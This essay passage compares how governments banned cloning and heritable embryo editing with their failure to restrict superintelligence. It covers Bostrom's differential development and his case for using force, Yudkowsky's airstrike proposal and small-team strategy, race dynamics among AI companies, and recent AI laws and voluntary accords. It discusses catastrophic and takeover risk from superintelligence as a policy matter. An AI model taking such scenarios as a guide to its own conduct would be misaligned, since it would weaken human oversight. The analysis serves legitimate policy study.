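They admitted that enforcement was perhaps the hardest part and left the details for later. They suggested creating a broadly representative body to publicly denounce likely violators, and defining two new international crimes, one for each kind of pregnancy. They wanted the International Criminal Court to try offenders but doubted it could do so soon. Gregory Stock, who supported germline enhancement, thought such a treaty could not be enforced because every country would gain by leaving it and capturing the market.

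Stock was probably right that somebody would break the rules. But a clinic needs doctors, patients and nine months for each pregnancy, and the child's DNA would be lifelong evidence of the violation. A few violations would produce only a few altered children, too few to form a new species.

In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama argued that existing American agencies judged whether a treatment was safe and effective, but not whether it was a good use of medicine. He wanted a new regulator that could permit therapy while restricting enhancement, with authority over both private and government-funded research. He knew that some people would evade its rules, but wrote that nobody thinks murder should be legal because people still commit it.

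Britain already had such an agency, and its experience shows how technology can develop faster than the law. The British act of 1990 defined an embryo by fertilisation, which cloning does not involve, so in November 2001 a court ruled that the act didn't cover cloned embryos. Parliament could close the apparent gap because nobody had yet produced a cloned baby. Within two weeks it passed a new law, with up to ten years in prison for anyone who placed such an embryo in a woman. A higher court later decided that the old act had covered cloned embryos after all.

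### The order of arrival

Bostrom thought there might be no time to correct some mistakes. He doubted that anyone could stop a technology with great commercial value, at least when it required no rare materials or large factories. The ozone layer can still recover if a few companies keep making chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single self-copying machine released into the environment might be enough to wipe out humanity. If each of 100 laboratories independently had a 99% chance of obeying a ban, the chance that all of them would obey it would be only about 37%. Fukuyama's comparison with murder does not apply to such a machine, because society survives individual murders.

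Bostrom therefore recommended "differential technological development", in which governments and researchers slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. In biology, this would mean having vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before anyone had better biological weapons.

This policy has a clear advantage over a ban because a country can develop vaccines without anyone else's agreement. But slowing down a dangerous technology can fail in the same way as a ban, because one laboratory that refuses to wait could build the weapon before the defence is ready.

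He applied the same reasoning to superintelligence and concluded that it should come early, before advanced nanotechnology. He argued that we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help design defences against destructive nanobots, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main exception was that nanotechnology might need to come first if it mattered that the first superintelligence was an upload, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

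Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 10% risk of disaster, and that a safe superintelligence would reduce the risk from nanotechnology to 1%. If superintelligence comes first, our chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%. Waiting to build superintelligence would be better only if the extra time reduced its risk from 10% to below 1%.

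Now suppose superintelligence carries a risk of 50% and nanotechnology only 5%, which a safe superintelligence would again cut to a tenth of that. Waiting is then better if it reduces the risk from superintelligence to just under 48%, which even a little more safety research might do.

Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology because he thought nanotechnology was more likely to cause extinction. Since then, nanobots have not been developed, and superintelligence looks much closer. Engineered germs remain a danger that a superintelligence might help with, but the reason he stressed most for hurrying to build one has largely disappeared.

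He also wanted to promote intelligence amplification, information technology and surveillance, because they would help against many dangers at once. More intelligent people might make wiser decisions, and surveillance could make regulations enforceable. He recognised that dictators could abuse surveillance, and wanted citizens to be able to monitor the agencies conducting it.

By Bostrom's own standard, however, a technology that helps attack and defence equally does not make anyone safer. Persson and Savulescu's later worry about cognitive enhancement also applies here. Bostrom's case therefore depends on people using their extra intelligence more for caution and cooperation than for weapons, which is plausible, but he gave little argument for it.

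### Force as a last resort

Bostrom accepted that some countries might refuse to cooperate. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just developed advanced nanotechnology. In this scenario, destructive nanobots would be much easier to design than a defence, plans for them might already be on the internet, and other laboratories would soon catch up. He wanted countries to agree on temporary limits and thorough monitoring. If a country still refused after every attempt at persuasion, he thought the others should use force.

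In this extreme case, he argued, the need to save humanity would override national sovereignty. A country that developed the technology without enough regulation would be committing an act of aggression, even if it had attacked nobody. The attackers could not wait for proof of the danger, because the event that proved it might end the world. They should do no more than necessary, and they might owe compensation to ordinary people in that country.

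Governments rarely have the certainty that makes this scenario's conclusion hard to avoid. Suppose one in 20 suspected programmes is dangerous, and intelligence agencies correctly judge 90% of the dangerous programmes and 90% of the harmless ones. Of every 1,000 suspected programmes, they would identify 45 dangerous ones and wrongly judge 95 harmless ones to be dangerous. About two in three strikes on these programmes would hit a country that posed no such threat. A year after Bostrom's paper came out, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

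The threat of force might also encourage countries to work in secret, or to get nuclear weapons first to deter an attack. Bombing a laboratory would not remove designs from the internet. The monitoring Bostrom describes would matter more than the bombing, since without it nobody would know whom to attack or whether an attack had worked.

Yudkowsky has since applied similar reasoning to machines. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for an international halt to large AI training runs and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A large data centre is much easier to identify than Bostrom's nanotechnology laboratory, but attacking one carries at least as great a risk of war, especially if it belongs to a nuclear power.

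### Building the safe one first

Under the handbook's rule, builders need to show that launching a superintelligence would be safer than the alternatives, not that the machine is safe. If a company thinks its own machine has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has 40%, it can argue that it should launch first. But the rival may have put its own risk at 20% and the company's at 40%, and the handbook does not name anyone to judge between them.

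The Singularity Institute's plan relied on a similar comparison. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky distinguished strategies that need everybody to cooperate, those that need a majority, and those that a sufficiently able group can carry out alone. He considered unanimous cooperation unworkable. He thought a majority might succeed given decades to act, but doubted there would be enough time. He favoured the third kind, in which a small team would solve the problem of friendliness and build the first superintelligence. That machine's lead would then protect everyone from later, worse ones.

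If many teams reason this way, each believes that it is the careful one and has a reason to hurry, and together they create the race they fear. In 2003 Hibbard criticized the institute for neglecting politics, and wanted governments to regulate anyone who built such machines. Yudkowsky could reply that regulation would not stop a secret project. But a small institute would also have had to outpace every company and government while doing extra work on safety.

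The institute never came close to building a superintelligence. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and concentrated on theory. Its ideas had more effect on other people. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, one of their first large investors, through its annual conference. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate artificial general intelligence, partly by getting many people interested in it. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but this is close to the outcome predicted in the objection. Yudkowsky has given up on the race to build superintelligence and now wants everyone to stop.

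### Laws on altered children

Annas's convention remained a draft. The United Nations did negotiate a cloning treaty proposed by France and Germany, but the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003) describes how the talks stalled. On 6 November 2003, a committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend them, with 15 abstentions. Governments broadly agreed that nobody should produce a cloned baby but disagreed over cloning embryos for medical research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning.

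Germany, Norway, France and Costa Rica already restricted inheritable genetic changes by law when Annas and colleagues wrote, and Israel had a five-year moratorium. *Heritable human genome editing* cites Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty, which allows doctors to change a patient's genome but forbids them to aim at changing the genomes of descendants. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions. They found no country that expressly permitted it.

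Restrictions in the United States are more fragile. The New Atlantis' *Part Four* calls American cloning policy a patchwork, with no federal prohibition and different laws in different states. Since late 2015, Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Such trials need the agency's permission, so this effectively bans them, but the ban ends if Congress fails to renew it.

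These rules did not stop He Jiankui from editing embryos in China. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. His violation killed no one, and governments had time to strengthen the law.

Many geneticists have supported such limits. The Nation's *Germline Warfare* quotes Eric Lander, a leader of the genome project, who wanted an absolute ban on human germline gene therapy, although he was not sure it should be permanent. In 2019 Lander joined other scientists in calling for a moratorium. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members develop treatments whose genetic changes patients do not pass on to their children, so they had a commercial as well as an ethical reason to avoid a scandal over edited babies.

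Stock's warning about countries competing for the market still applies. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, an American embryo-editing company whose backers include Altman, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would not try to produce a child before it had shown the method was safe.

### Limits on machines

No country is known to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for such a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement resembles Joy's relinquishment, but it covers only superintelligence and sets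 conditions for lifting the ban. It also puts the burden of proof on the builders, as Annas wanted. No major government had adopted it by early October 2026.

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws regulating AI developers, but none of these laws prohibits trying to build a superintelligence. The European Union requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

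On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence, the Associated Press reported. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor would help with one weakness of the handbook's rule, because someone other than the builder would examine the case for safety. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it if a company ignores the auditor.

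Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that it had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. As in the handbook's comparison, the behaviour of rivals partly determines how much risk a company will accept.

### Why embryos met bans and machines did not

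Money explains part of the difference. AI companies have customers, investors and lobbyists, while nobody was earning much from edited embryos when legislators banned them. But in 2005 AI companies had little money at stake in superintelligence, and governments still did not ban it. Legislators could already picture an altered child, partly because Dolly the sheep had shown in 1997 that scientists could clone a mammal, but hardly any of them took superintelligence seriously.

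The ban on editing embryos also did little harm to patients, because most of them could choose an unaffected embryo instead. Embryo selection doesn't work reliably for some women with faults in their mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own DNA. In 2015 the British Parliament allowed doctors to use healthy mitochondria from a donor, although daughters can pass them on to their own children. Doctors reported the first eight British births in 2025. Legislators were willing to relax their opposition to an inheritable change for a clear medical benefit, and AI offers benefits to far more people.

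Medicine also had regulators before anyone could edit an embryo. A fertility clinic in Britain needed a licence, and an American company needed permission to test a new treatment on people. Software developers generally needed neither. This supports Fukuyama's case for an agency, because a government can stop something much more easily when people already need permission to do it.

Difficulty of enforcement is a poor explanation. A skilled team could edit an embryo in an ordinary fertility laboratory, while companies train the leading AI models in huge data centres with chips from very few manufacturers. Inspectors could find these data centres more easily. People could still get around a ban on training if researchers learned to build equally capable models with much less computing power, or if somebody copied a finished model. But Bostrom had expected bans to fail when a technology needed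 no large facilities, and so far the most advanced AI has needed them.

Rivalry between countries probably matters more. A government that allowed embryo editing would wait about twenty years for the children to grow up and provide any advantage, but a better AI model can help its companies and armed forces within months. The United States found it fairly easy to give up biological weapons because it had little use for them. Governments would have a similar reason to give up superintelligence if they believed it would endanger whoever built it, but most still seem more afraid that another country will build it first.
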